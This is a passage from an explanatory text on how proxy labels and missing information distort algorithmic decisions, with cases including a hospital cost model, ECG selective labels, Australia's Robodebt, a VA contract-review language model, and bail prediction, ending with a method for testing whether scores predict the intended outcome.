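Accurate predictions of cost still misrepresented patients' health because the hospital's Black patients generated less spending than equally sick white patients. For the same number of chronic conditions, they cost $1,801 less per year on average. In the terms used above, cost was need plus an error, and the error was lower for Black patients. The researchers suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. The software's makers had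 left race out of its inputs, but this did not prevent the distortion.

To see how much the error affected who got help, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

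That simulation avoids using cost as a proxy for illness, but it measures need by the number of chronic conditions, which is also a proxy. It also doesn't establish which patients would benefit from the programme, and they may not be the sickest.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, excluding race and varying only the label. The table shows how much of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

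| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was slightly better than the others at finding the outcome the team had trained it on. A developer who saw only the first three columns could defend choosing any of the models. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

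The hospital's doctors could overrule the scores, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. The difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test.

The researchers shared their results with the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the data and the training method but replaced the label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

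There were sensible reasons to choose cost. The programmes existed partly to save money, sick people cost more on average, and the Society of Actuaries had also evaluated ten widely used products by how well they predicted cost. The mistake is more worrying because a competent team could easily repeat it.

These findings date from 2019 and cover only one product, though, and the patient data are older. At the time, the manufacturer was planning to build an improved label into a later version. The 17.7% figure therefore can't be assumed to describe care programmes today, and finding the current figure would take a new audit with the same access to the software.

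### Learning only from the patients doctors tested

In the health-cost study, every patient had a label. In many other settings, an earlier decision determines who gets one, as with the coeliac model. Such selective labels leave the model with less data on everyone else, which makes it less certain about them, and can also make it rank people in the wrong order.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies this in predicting acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors start with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. To confirm the diagnosis, they have to pass a catheter into the patient's arteries, which they do only for patients they select. Some forms of the disease usually show on an ECG, but others, such as unstable angina, may not.

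An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. An emergency department sees 1,000 patients with normal ECGs and 1,000 with alarming ones. In each group, 100 patients have a form of the disease that the ECG can't show. Another 200 in the alarming group have a form that it does show. The true rates of disease are therefore 10% in the normal group and 30% in the alarming group.

The doctors use the catheter on patients with normal ECGs only when something else worries them, such as a blood test or the patient's description of the pain. Suppose they therefore test 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are not. Half of the tested patients with normal ECGs then have the disease. Suppose the doctors also test half of the patients with alarming ECGs, without regard to other signs. They find the disease in 150 of the 500 they test, or 30%.

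| | Normal ECG | Alarming ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, among all patients | 10% | 30% |
| Ill, among tested patients | 50% | 30% |
| Ill, among untested patients | about 1% | 30% |

A model that receives only the ECGs and the test results will correctly learn that, among tested patients, a normal ECG means higher risk. This pattern exists because the doctors used other information, which the model doesn't have, to decide whom to test. If the hospital then uses the model on untested patients, the model will put the safest people at the top of the list.

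In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues found that the reversal happened only when testing was selective and the ECG couldn't show some cases of the disease. With the strictest selection, a model for the broad diagnosis became worse than chance among untested patients once those undetectable cases made up about 35% to 40% of the disease. The simulation used exact probabilities, so more data or better training would not have helped.

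The team also found the reversal in real records. It trained three models on patients at one hospital who had received a catheter, to predict which of them would need a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among such patients, the models scored an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77, which many developers would accept. The team then applied the models to 42,671 untested patients and checked who had a major heart problem or died within thirty days. The AUC fell to between 0.38 and 0.48. Random ranking would give 0.5, so the models tended to rank patients who had these outcomes below those who did not, slightly in some cases and badly in others.

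The researchers used different outcome measures for the two groups because nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries. They call the thirty-day outcome imperfect, and some of the fall could come from the change in measure. Two other outcomes, including death alone, gave broadly similar results.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed only the label. They trained separate models on the ECGs of patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone catheter examinations, and applied them to the untested patients at the first hospital. A model trained to recognise heart attacks from a blocked artery, which tend to show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.71. Among untested patients, the rate of major heart problems rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of its scores to 30.5% in the highest. The model for unstable angina had an AUC of 0.31, and the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest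 tenth of its scores to 5.7% in the highest. The model for the broad diagnosis had an AUC of 0.52, because risk was high at both ends of its scale.

This fits the researchers' account, but another cause may also contribute. The Chongqing patients without unstable angina included many who were having a heart attack. A model could identify unstable angina partly by giving low scores to ECGs that show a heart attack, even though those patients are in danger.

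Whichever explanation is right, an accurate diagnosis can still be a bad label for a model that lacks the information doctors used to make it. Reweighting the simulated data by the ECG alone did not repair the ranking. Reweighting by the true chance of being tested, which depended partly on the doctors' other information, did work, but a real hospital seldom has a record of that.

### Honest mistakes in a fraud label

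Grouping several diseases under one name caused problems for the ECG models. A British model for checking welfare claims had a similar problem because its label recorded any inaccuracy in a claim, grouping people who had made an honest mistake with people who had committed fraud.

Suppose a model meant to detect fraud is trained on a label that counts any inaccuracy in a claim. In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 claimants with steady jobs commit fraud and 10 make mistakes. Of 1,000 claimants with irregular hours and several employers, 10 commit fraud and 60 make mistakes, because their forms are harder to fill in. The model learns inaccuracy rates of 3% and 7%, so it directs investigators to the second group, which has half as much fraud. The label overstates fraud more for people with more complicated circumstances.

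A welfare agency may want to find both honest and dishonest overpayments, since they cost the same. Its purpose is then to correct payments, and a telephone call would be more sensible than a fraud investigation. The agency can't choose between those actions if its label doesn't separate the two kinds of overpayment.

### What selection adds

The errors described so far exist in the data before anyone acts on a score, but acting on the score can make them matter more. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it their target.

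One reason is that selecting people with the highest recorded need also selects for errors in the records. Suppose residents' needs and the errors in their records are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Take one standard deviation of need as the unit. If the city could measure need perfectly and selected the 500 neediest of its 50,000 residents, their need would average about 2.7 units above the mean. If it selected 500 people by the noisy record instead, their records would average about 3.8 units above the mean, but half of this would be error, so their true need would average only about 1.9 units above the mean.

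The city has therefore picked people whose records exaggerate their needs, and the nurses will find less need than the records suggested. The city still does far better than if it had chosen names at random, which would give an average of zero. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay on formalising Goodhart's law, argues that when the noise is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size, the best policy is still to push the proxy as high as possible.

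Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the records are perfect, except that a billing fault adds 10 units to the scores of 250 residents with ordinary health, who make up 0.5% of the population. If the city visited everyone in the top half of the list, these residents would take 1% of the places. If it had only 500 places, they would take half. Strict selection concentrates the same fault, so a proxy that works well for a broad programme can fail badly in a narrow one.

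The essay is mainly about another reason: people can raise a proxy at the expense of something else they want. Its example is an old story about Soviet nail factories whose managers had to produce as many nails as possible and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depended on the number, size and strength of the nails. Counting nails was a good guide for deciding how many machines to install, because extra machines affected only the number. It was a bad guide for choosing the mould, because a smaller mould gives more nails by making each one smaller.

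If a factory is badly run, its managers can often improve everything at once, and pursuing a proxy does no harm. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that most working organisations have already made the easy improvements, so improving one measure further makes another worse. Even then, pursuing the proxy can help for a while. If the factory has been making too few nails of needlessly high quality, for instance, its managers can do some good by making more nails of lower quality, but they will do harm if they keep going.

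A reader's comment on the essay gives a numerical example. Suppose the goal is to maximize x + y, but only x can be measured, and x² + y² cannot exceed 2. The best choice is x = 1 and y = 1, for a total of 2. Raising x from a low value increases the total at first, but raising it to its maximum, about 1.41, forces y to zero and reduces the total to about 1.41.

The home-visit programme could have this problem if the city rewarded its nurses for low admission figures. The nurses could reduce admissions by preventing illness, or by persuading sick people not to call an ambulance. Admissions were a reasonable measure while nobody had a reason to influence them. The specification also counts deaths outside hospital, partly for this reason.

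### When a proxy is the better choice

A proxy may still be the better choice when the direct measure is so rare or noisy that a model can learn little from it. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) defend using proxies on these grounds, mainly with examples from marketing.

A good decision doesn't require an accurate estimate of the effect. Suppose a firm will send an offer to any customer if doing so would raise their chance of buying by at least 1 percentage point. For one customer the true effect is 2 points and a model estimates 5, so the firm correctly sends the offer. For another customer the true effect is 1.1 points and a different model estimates 0.9. The second model's error is fifteen times smaller, but the firm wrongly withholds the offer. The decision depends on which side of the threshold the estimate falls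 or, if only a fixed number of people can be chosen, on how the estimates rank them.

Somewhat biased data can sometimes lead to better decisions than a clean experiment. Experiments are usually small, so their estimates are noisy, and some fall on the wrong side of the decision threshold by chance. A firm often has far more ordinary records, which give steadier estimates. If the bias in those records is modest, or pushes the estimates toward the right decision, using them leads to fewer wrong decisions than using the experiment.

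Fernández-Loría and Provost tested a proxy on data from Criteo, an advertising company that had randomly chosen which of nearly 14 million users to show advertisements. They trained one model to predict the effect of an advertisement on each user, and another to predict only whether a user would buy without seeing one. The second model was better at finding the users whom an advertisement would persuade, although it was not trained to predict that effect and had less than a sixth as much training data, none of it from users who had seen an advertisement.

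The features that predicted whether someone would buy also predicted whether an advertisement would persuade them to, and buying was much easier to predict. Few people buy because of a single advertisement, so a model of the advertisement's effect has very little signal to learn from.

The researchers give three conditions under which predicting the outcome is a reasonable substitute for predicting the effect:

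- The outcome and the effect are correlated.
- The outcome is easier to estimate, because data on one of the options are scarce or the effect is small beside the noise.
- The institution uses the predictions only to rank people.

Because these conditions work together, a moderate correlation may be enough if the outcome is far easier to estimate. The approach has done badly in campaigns to keep customers from leaving, where it is important to identify people whom an offer would affect negatively.

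The invented home-visit programme fails the first condition. Its frail residents have the highest risk but gain very little from visits, so a ranking by risk puts them first no matter how precisely the city estimates that risk. The financial-aid nudges also failed this condition, because they helped the students in the middle most. An advertiser may have better reason than a nurse to expect that the people with the highest predicted probability are also the most responsive.

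The three conditions also leave out how the error is distributed among people. Cost was easy to measure, it correlated well with illness, and the hospital used it to rank patients. It still moved Black patients down the list because its error depended on race. A proxy that improves decisions on average can still put a group at a disadvantage when its error depends on group membership. An institution should therefore add a fourth condition, that the error does not differ much between the people it has to compare.

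An institution can train a model on a proxy and still check it against the real goal. Fernández-Loría and Provost recommend randomised experiments for judging any method of choosing whom to treat, including those that use proxies, and point out that evaluation usually needs much less data than training. The places the city gives out by lot in the first year might be too few to train a model to predict who gains from a visit, but they could still give the council a rough idea of whether visits help the people at the top of a simpler ranking more than those further down.

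## How relevant information drops out of the decision

The city's system might give the same score to two elderly diabetics, one with a daughter who comes every evening and one with nobody. It could miss the difference in four ways:

- **Nobody recorded the fact.** No file says who helps each resident.
- **The system doesn't receive it.** A doctor mentioned the daughter in a letter, but the system uses only hospital bills.
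- **It carries no weight.** The system receives the fact, which affects how much the resident needs a nurse but doesn't affect the proxy.
- **The objective leaves it out.** The daughter is close to collapse from exhaustion, and the system counts only the resident's own health.

These failures look alike from outside because in each one a relevant fact doesn't affect the result. But they need different remedies. Adding data, the obvious remedy, helps only when the system never received the fact.

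### Facts that nobody recorded

Software with fixed criteria can use only the facts its designers made room for. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver in the US. One question was about foot problems. An assessor who visited an amputee entered that there were none, which was literally true, but the form had no place to record the amputation. An official deciding the case in person could have followed the question's purpose instead of its wording.

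An automated decision system can miss a relevant fact because its designers didn't think to ask for it, because it arose after the last update, or because it is too rare for anyone to have given it a field.

When a fact is missing from the data, a model predicts the average for people whose records are otherwise the same. Suppose 100 residents have identical records. 80 live with someone and have a 10% chance of an emergency admission, while 20 live alone and have a 60% chance. If the register doesn't record who lives alone, the model gives all 100 a score of 20%. That is the correct average for the group, but it is 10 points too high for the 80 who live with someone and 40 points too low for the 20 who most need attention.

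### Robodebt

In other cases someone has already recorded the fact, but the system uses a cruder version of it. Australia's Robodebt scheme made this mistake nationwide. It began as a pilot in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Catherine Holmes led the royal commission that investigated the scheme and produced the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

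The scheme needed only simple arithmetic. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, which they reported to the welfare agency while they were receiving payments. The tax office had the total that each employer had paid them over a longer period. The scheme compared the two, and if they didn't match, the person had to explain the difference online. Services Australia, the government's welfare agency, acknowledges that it used averaging when a difference remained unexplained. It divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's earnings in each one.

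Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, for a total of $26,000. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a benefit, correctly reporting that she earns nothing.

| | Each of the first 13 fortnights | Each of the last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging shows | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The averaged figures still add up to $26,000, but they show her earning $1,000 a fortnight while on benefit. Suppose, as an invented example, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. Earnings of $1,000 would reduce each payment by $425. Over 13 fortnights, this would produce a debt of $5,525, even though she owes nothing.

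Another person might really have earned $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. Both people have the same annual total, so no formula that uses only the total can be right for both.

The size of the error depended on the period over which income was averaged. If the employer had given the exact dates of the woman's job, and the calculation had used them, averaging would have worked in her case. The calculation did often use the employer's dates, but Professor Peter Whiteford, who analysed data for the inquiry, told the university magazine ANU Reporter that for many people it averaged income over the financial year. He noted in The Conversation that this effectively assumed stable earnings, which was particularly unlikely for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

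The woman's payslips and bank statements would show the missing fact, as would the reports she had already made to the agency. The scheme did give people a chance to explain, but some would have needed payslips from several years earlier, and if they didn't reply, the agency could claim a debt based on the average alone.

The Robodebt Royal Commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept claiming debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports a total of $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

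### The veterans' contracts

Language models can process letters, notes and contracts that older software could not use. Relevant information can still drop out, though, because someone has to decide how much text to give the models and what to ask about it.

In 2025 ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined a tool for reviewing contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, built the first version on his second day at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The tool used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel them, and flagged more than 2,000.

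The main criterion was whether a contract directly supported patient care. ProPublica obtained the prompt, the model's written instructions, and asked experts to assess it. The prompt described direct patient care in some detail, but it did not define "core medical/benefits" or explain what made a consultant necessary, and it left the model to judge which medical equipment was "critical". The model also had to judge whether the VA could do the work itself and whether the price was reasonable, without any information about the VA's staff or normal prices. It flagged contracts for internet service at VA offices on the grounds that connectivity was several layers removed from clinical care and that the VA could probably provide it in-house.

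The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract, although experts pointed out that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text. The tool also extracted each contract's value from this text, even though public databases already held the correct figures. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, but some were worth as little as $35,000.

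For one contract, the model extracted none of the required details and filled every field with "not found". It still labelled the contract munchable, because it had no evidence of direct clinical support and assumed that the services were administrative. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, and its text described them as critical safety devices. The missing information counted against the contract, much as an unanswered query counted against people in the Robodebt scheme.

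Later changes to the prompt made this worse. ProPublica found that the only clarifications based on past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. If nobody also corrects the wrongful flags, each revision is likely to produce more of them.

It is unclear how much harm the tool did. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for developing cancer treatments. But the VA may have cancelled some for other reasons. Lavingia said no contract ended without human review, and the VA said its staff reviewed each one several times. Some employees told ProPublica that in an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, they had little time to defend a contract, in one case a few hours.

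### A relevant fact with zero weight

Even if the city's system receives all the information it should, a relevant fact can still have no effect on its decision, because training adjusts the model only to predict the proxy.

For people with the same features X, the score with the lowest average squared error is their average proxy value, E[Y | X]. Now add a yes/no feature, B. The best score becomes E[Y | X, B]. Suppose that people with and without B have the same average proxy value whenever their other features match:

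E[Y | X, B = 1] = E[Y | X, B = 0]

The best model then gives them the same score, so B has no weight. The construct, Y*, does not appear in this argument, so the result would be the same even if B doubled a person's need.

For example, let A mean that a resident has a heart condition that the hospital treats, and let B mean that she has severe depression that nobody treats. Each is 1 if she has the condition and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose that

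need = 2 + 2A + 4B

cost = 2 + 2A

and that the city trains its model to predict cost.

| Conditions | Need | Cost, and the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Only A | 4 | 4 |
| Only B | 6 | 2 |
| Both | 8 | 4 |

The person with only B has a need of 6, but she ranks below the person with only A, whose need is 4, and ties with someone who has neither condition. The model has made no errors, because its score equals each resident's cost.

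Training cannot correct this. Suppose the model gave B a weight of w, so that it predicted 2 + 2A + wB. The prediction would be wrong by w for everyone with B. If half the residents have B, the average squared error is w²/2. A weight of 4, which matches B's contribution to need, gives an error of 8, while a weight of zero gives no error, so training moves w to zero. In real data, where costs also vary by chance, a small sample might leave B with a little weight, but a larger sample would remove it.

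The argument uses squared error, but if B has no effect on the proxy at all, another standard loss function wouldn't make the system use B either. Every standard loss function compares the prediction with the proxy, and B contains no information about the proxy that the other features lack.

Real features seldom have a weight of exactly zero, but a weight that is too small can cause the same error. If cost were 2 + 2A + B, the person with only B would score 3 and still rank below the person with only A. The weight can even be negative if people with B avoid doctors. Something similar happened in the health-cost study, where Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients.

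A feature can also get weight for the wrong reason. Suppose the city's records omit A, and that 80% of people with B also have A, compared with 20% of people without B. The average cost is then 3.6 for people with B and 2.4 for people without it, so the model gives B a weight of 1.2. That weight reflects the heart condition, not the need that depression creates. If the city later adds A to the records, the weight on B will fall back to zero.

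### Consequences that the objective leaves out

Even if the proxy matches the construct perfectly, the system's objective may leave out other consequences that the decision maker cares about. Each of these is an **omitted payoff**.

The best-known study of this, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), concerns bail hearings, in which an American judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. It uses records from New York City to compare judges' decisions with a machine learning model. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained the model mainly on that outcome.

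A judge who releases someone the model rates as high risk may have a reason that the model leaves out, even if the release looks like a mistake. Judges might care more about violent crime than missed court dates, for instance, or about racial inequity in who goes to jail. A model that doesn't account for these aims could easily predict missed court dates better than judges do and still lead to worse decisions.

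Suppose two defendants each have a 20% chance of missing court, and a missed court date does 100 units of harm, so releasing either one has an expected harm of 20 units. Jail would do 10 units of harm to the first defendant, who has no job or family. It would do 40 to the second, who would lose her job and whose two children would go into care. A court that wants to minimise total harm should jail the first defendant and release the second. A system that only compares each defendant's risk with a single threshold has to treat them the same way.

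Kleinberg and colleagues tested for omitted payoffs by measuring them separately. They checked how the model's release decisions would affect other outcomes, including violent crime, and trained models to predict those outcomes directly. To test whether the gains depended on jailing more Black and Hispanic defendants, they constrained the racial make-up of the jail population and measured how much of the improvement remained.

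The researchers also had to deal with selective labels, since they couldn't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore start with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and test whether jailing additional defendants from this group, in the order the model ranked them, would prevent more crime than the stricter judges' decisions had.

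The paper's main measure of "crime" is failing to appear in court. In one simulation, the model's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the researchers found that a court could get these gains while also reducing racial disparities. These results make it much less likely that the judges' apparent mistakes came from caring about violence or race.

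However, the test can cover only recorded consequences, and the court records did not show whether a defendant's children went into care. If a court used the model to jail 40% fewer people, fewer children would probably go into care. If it jailed the same number of people but chose different ones, the number of children going into care could rise or fall.

Medical alert systems have also omitted payoffs. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Every alert interrupts someone, and staff who receive too many may start to ignore them. A target that records only whether a patient has sepsis doesn't account for either effect.

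### When more data helps

People who propose more data usually mean more people or more facts about each person, but more data can also mean a new outcome to predict.

More facts would have fixed the arithmetic in Robodebt, since fortnightly payslips show exactly what a person earned and when. They would have helped with only some of the veterans' contracts. The full text of the ceiling-lift contract would have included the statement that the lifts were critical safety devices. But someone at the VA had to decide whether internet service directly supports patient care, because the full text of an internet contract would not settle that.

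In the example with A and B, the city already has both facts about everyone, and more data of either kind would not help. It needs a different label. It could pay nurses to assess the needs of a few thousand residents in person and train the model on their assessments. If the nurses judged well, B would get a weight close to 4.

When the objective omits a payoff, adding features can make the decision worse. Suppose the court adds a feature for having young children, and parents miss court slightly more often because they can't find childcare. The mother's risk rises from 20% to 25%, while the other defendant's stays at 20%. If the threshold is 22%, the system now recommends jailing her and releasing him, the opposite of what the court should do. Her having children is relevant because jail would do her family so much harm, but the model uses it only to predict whether she will appear. To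 account for that harm, the court would have to include it in the objective or give judges a rule for weighing it against the risk.

Collecting more facts also has drawbacks. To learn who helps each resident, the city has to ask old people who comes to their homes and when, and the answers would help a burglar. Some residents may refuse to register. If the system would give the answers no weight, those who do register give up their privacy for no benefit.

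Adding fields also adds errors. If each field is wrong for 2% of residents, and the errors are independent, a record with 20 fields has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Facts such as who helps a resident each day go out of date quickly, and a false entry that a daughter visits every evening could be worse than a blank. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant information in a prompt can also confuse a language model, and that adding instructions to fix errors can backfire.

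People can also do worse with more information. Judges see a defendant's manner and appearance, which the bail model did not have. Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model that used only the recorded facts to predict judges' decisions, and found that following its predictions would give better results than the judges' actual decisions. The other things judges responded to seem to have added more noise than useful knowledge. A few unrecorded facts may still be decisive, but an institution should have some evidence that a fact improves decisions before it starts collecting it.

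### Changing one fact

A designer can find where a fact drops out by changing it and following the change through the system. She starts with a realistic case and makes a copy with one relevant fact changed. Before running either, she asks people who know the work whether the change should raise or lower the score, and whether it should alter the decision. She then runs both and compares the results.

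In the home-visit programme, she might take the record of a resident who injects insulin with his daughter's help and change it so that nobody helps him. A nurse would say that he now needs a visit much more.

| What happens to the change | What is wrong | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| There is nowhere to enter it | Nobody records the fact | Add a field, or give residents a way to reach a person |
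| It appears in his file but not in the model's input | The system doesn't receive the fact | Supply the missing record |
| It reaches the model, but the score stays the same | The fact carries no weight for the proxy | Choose a target that the fact affects |
| The score is right about the outcome it predicts, but the decision ignores another consequence | The objective omits a payoff | Change the objective, or the rule for acting on the score |

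The designer should look at the score as well as the decision, because the score can change a lot without crossing the threshold. She also needs to test several starting cases. Losing a daughter's help matters a great deal to a man who can't give himself injections and much less to a healthy man, so testing only the healthy man could wrongly suggest that the fact doesn't affect the score. She has to change some facts together. If she edits a man's record to show that he has no help but leaves his daughter listed as his carer, the test will only show how the system handles a contradiction.

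She should also change something that ought to make no difference, such as the order of two paragraphs in a letter. If this changes the decision as much as losing a carer does, the earlier result is little evidence that the system takes the loss of a carer into account.

Testing a language model requires repeated runs because it can give different answers to the same text. If a model recommends a visit in 10 of 20 runs when the text mentions the daughter and 12 of 20 when it doesn't, the difference could easily be chance. If the figures are 2 and 19, mentioning her clearly affects the recommendation.

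Removing all the facts is also a useful test. A tester could have submitted a blank contract to the veterans' tool. If the tool had labelled it munchable, as it labelled the contract whose fields were all "not found", the designer would have known that the tool recommended cancellation by default. She could then have added a third answer, "not enough information", and sent contracts with that answer to a person.

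Testing Robodebt on two invented people would have been enough to expose its flaw. Both earn $26,000 in a year and report their income honestly every fortnight, but one earns it evenly through the year and the other earns it all in the first half, then goes on benefit. Neither owes anything, so any debt the system calculates is an error. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that agencies document the basis for the assumptions behind such schemes, including the sources of their data. The assumption that recipients earn the same amount every fortnight would have been easy to challenge if someone had written it down.

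A score can move in the right direction even when the model gives a fact the wrong weight. The model that gave B a weight of 1.2 instead of 4 would pass if the designer checked only whether the score went up. The designer can catch the error by asking nurses how a resident with only B should rank against one with only A, and comparing the model's order with theirs.

The designer can change only the facts she thinks of, and she may never have visited an elderly diabetic. The Royal Commission also recommended that Services Australia genuinely consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes. For the home visits, the city could ask each nurse to describe the last few residents she changed her mind about, and what changed it. The designer could start with those facts.

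## Testing whether a system predicts the wrong thing

Changing one fact in one record shows how a system treats that fact, but not whether its scores as a whole reflect its purpose or something else in the records, such as how close people live to a hospital. To find that out, a tester has to compare many cases, using some information besides the labels used to train the model.

### What accuracy can't show

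Two cities could have identical health registers, with the same residents, features and emergency admissions. In the first city, the hospital admitted nearly everyone who fell seriously ill. In the second, many people who lived far from the hospital fell ill at home and never called an ambulance. A model trained on either register would have the same weights, scores and accuracy, because training and testing use only the register. The accuracy figure therefore can't be used to tell which city it came from.

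Developers usually test a model on cases they kept out of training. This catches a model that has memorised its training cases, but it misses systematic errors in the labels, because the test cases have the same kind of labels with the same errors.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes an Amazon recruiting algorithm that penalised applications from women's colleges. It also describes an admissions algorithm that St George's Medical School withdrew, which had learned from past decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. If testers measure such a system's accuracy by how closely it matches past decisions, it will score higher for reproducing the prejudice in them.

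### Comparing a good outcome with a bad one

Coston proposes a test of discriminant validity, which a score lacks if it measures something its designers did not intend. The idea comes from psychology, where a questionnaire for depression might instead detect anxiety, since the two often occur together. Psychologists have usually checked for this by comparing correlations, but they have no agreed rule for how much more strongly a score must correlate with what it is meant to measure than with something else. Coston borrows the logic of a placebo trial, in which researchers look for an effect where there should be none and doubt their main result if they find one.

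Suppose the city fears that its score for emergency admission mostly identifies people who live near the hospital. The test has five steps:

1. The tester names at least one permissible outcome, a reasonable stand-in for the construct, such as a nurse's finding that a resident is seriously ill. She also names an impermissible outcome, here living within ten kilometres of the hospital. She needs a yes-or-no answer on both for every resident in the test.
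2. She recalibrates the score for each outcome separately. A score of 0.6 for admission doesn't mean a 60% chance of living near the hospital. She therefore sets some residents aside and uses them to fit a curve, P = 1 / (1 + exp(A × score + B)), that turns each score into a probability of the outcome. Illness and distance each get their own A and B. Statisticians call this Platt scaling.
3. She calculates two losses for each remaining resident. Log loss, one of the two formulas Coston tried, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the true answer. Suppose one woman's score becomes a 40% chance of serious illness and a 70% chance of living nearby, and both are true of her. Her losses are −ln 0.4 = 0.92 for illness and −ln 0.7 = 0.36 for distance.
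4. She subtracts the loss for illness from the loss for distance. The woman's difference is −0.56, which counts against the score. The tester ranks all the residents' differences by size, ignoring the signs, then puts the signs back and adds up the ranks. (This is a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.) The p-value is the chance of a total at least this high if the score predicted illness no better than distance.
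5. She corrects for repeated tests, because someone who runs twenty tests at the 5% level should expect about one false pass by luck if every score is bad. Under Holm's correction, she sorts the p-values and compares the smallest of n with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on. She stops at the first one that is too large, and every test from there on fails.

If she has several permissible outcomes, in the fourth step she instead ranks each resident's losses from lowest to highest and averages the impermissible outcome's rank across residents. With three permissible outcomes, she would expect an average of 2.5 if the score predicted all four outcomes equally well. She then shuffles the losses within each case many times to see how often chance produces an average as high as the real one.

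The score may predict the impermissible outcome to some extent and still pass, as long as it predicts the intended outcome better. For example, if sick people tend to move closer to hospitals, even a perfect measure of illness will be correlated with distance from a hospital.

A pass is fairly strong evidence that a score predicts the right thing, because the method limits the chance that a bad score passes to 5%. A failure is inconclusive, because nothing limits the chance that a good score fails. Suppose a regulator tests 100 scores, of which 80 are good. The test fails 19 of the 20 bad scores, but it also fails 60 of the good ones because the samples are too small to distinguish them from bad ones. Of the 79 scores that failed, 60 are good.

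After a failure, Coston advises collecting more test data first. If the score still fails, the developers should reconsider the target and whether the task suits prediction. They should not keep adjusting the model until it passes, because some version will eventually pass by luck.

### Law students and defendants

Coston tried the method on American law-school data. The model used students' undergraduate grades and admissions test scores to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall law-school grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible outcomes were gender and race, with race recorded only as white or non-white.

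The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes in 45.7% of cases and the best predicted in 2.4%. It failed for race, with a p-value of about 1. Race was the best predicted outcome in 91% of cases and the worst in 5%.

Coston also tested a model trained to hide race. One part learns to predict grades while another learns to predict the student's race from what the first part has learned, and training penalises the first part when the prediction of race is accurate. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race and 0.14 to 0.21 with the permissible outcomes, so someone who looked only at correlations might have approved it. It still failed the test for race, again with a p-value of about 1.

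The second application was COMPAS, with data from Broward County, Florida. Simple models that use only age and prior offences do about as well, which raises the suspicion that such scores mainly identify young defendants. Coston used re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome and being under 25 as the impermissible one, but stressed that re-arrest is a poor stand-in for crime. The aim was to test whether the score contained anything beyond age, not to object to age as a feature.

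The test did not show that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25 (the p-value was about 1). It also did not show this for a model that Coston trained on the same data without race.

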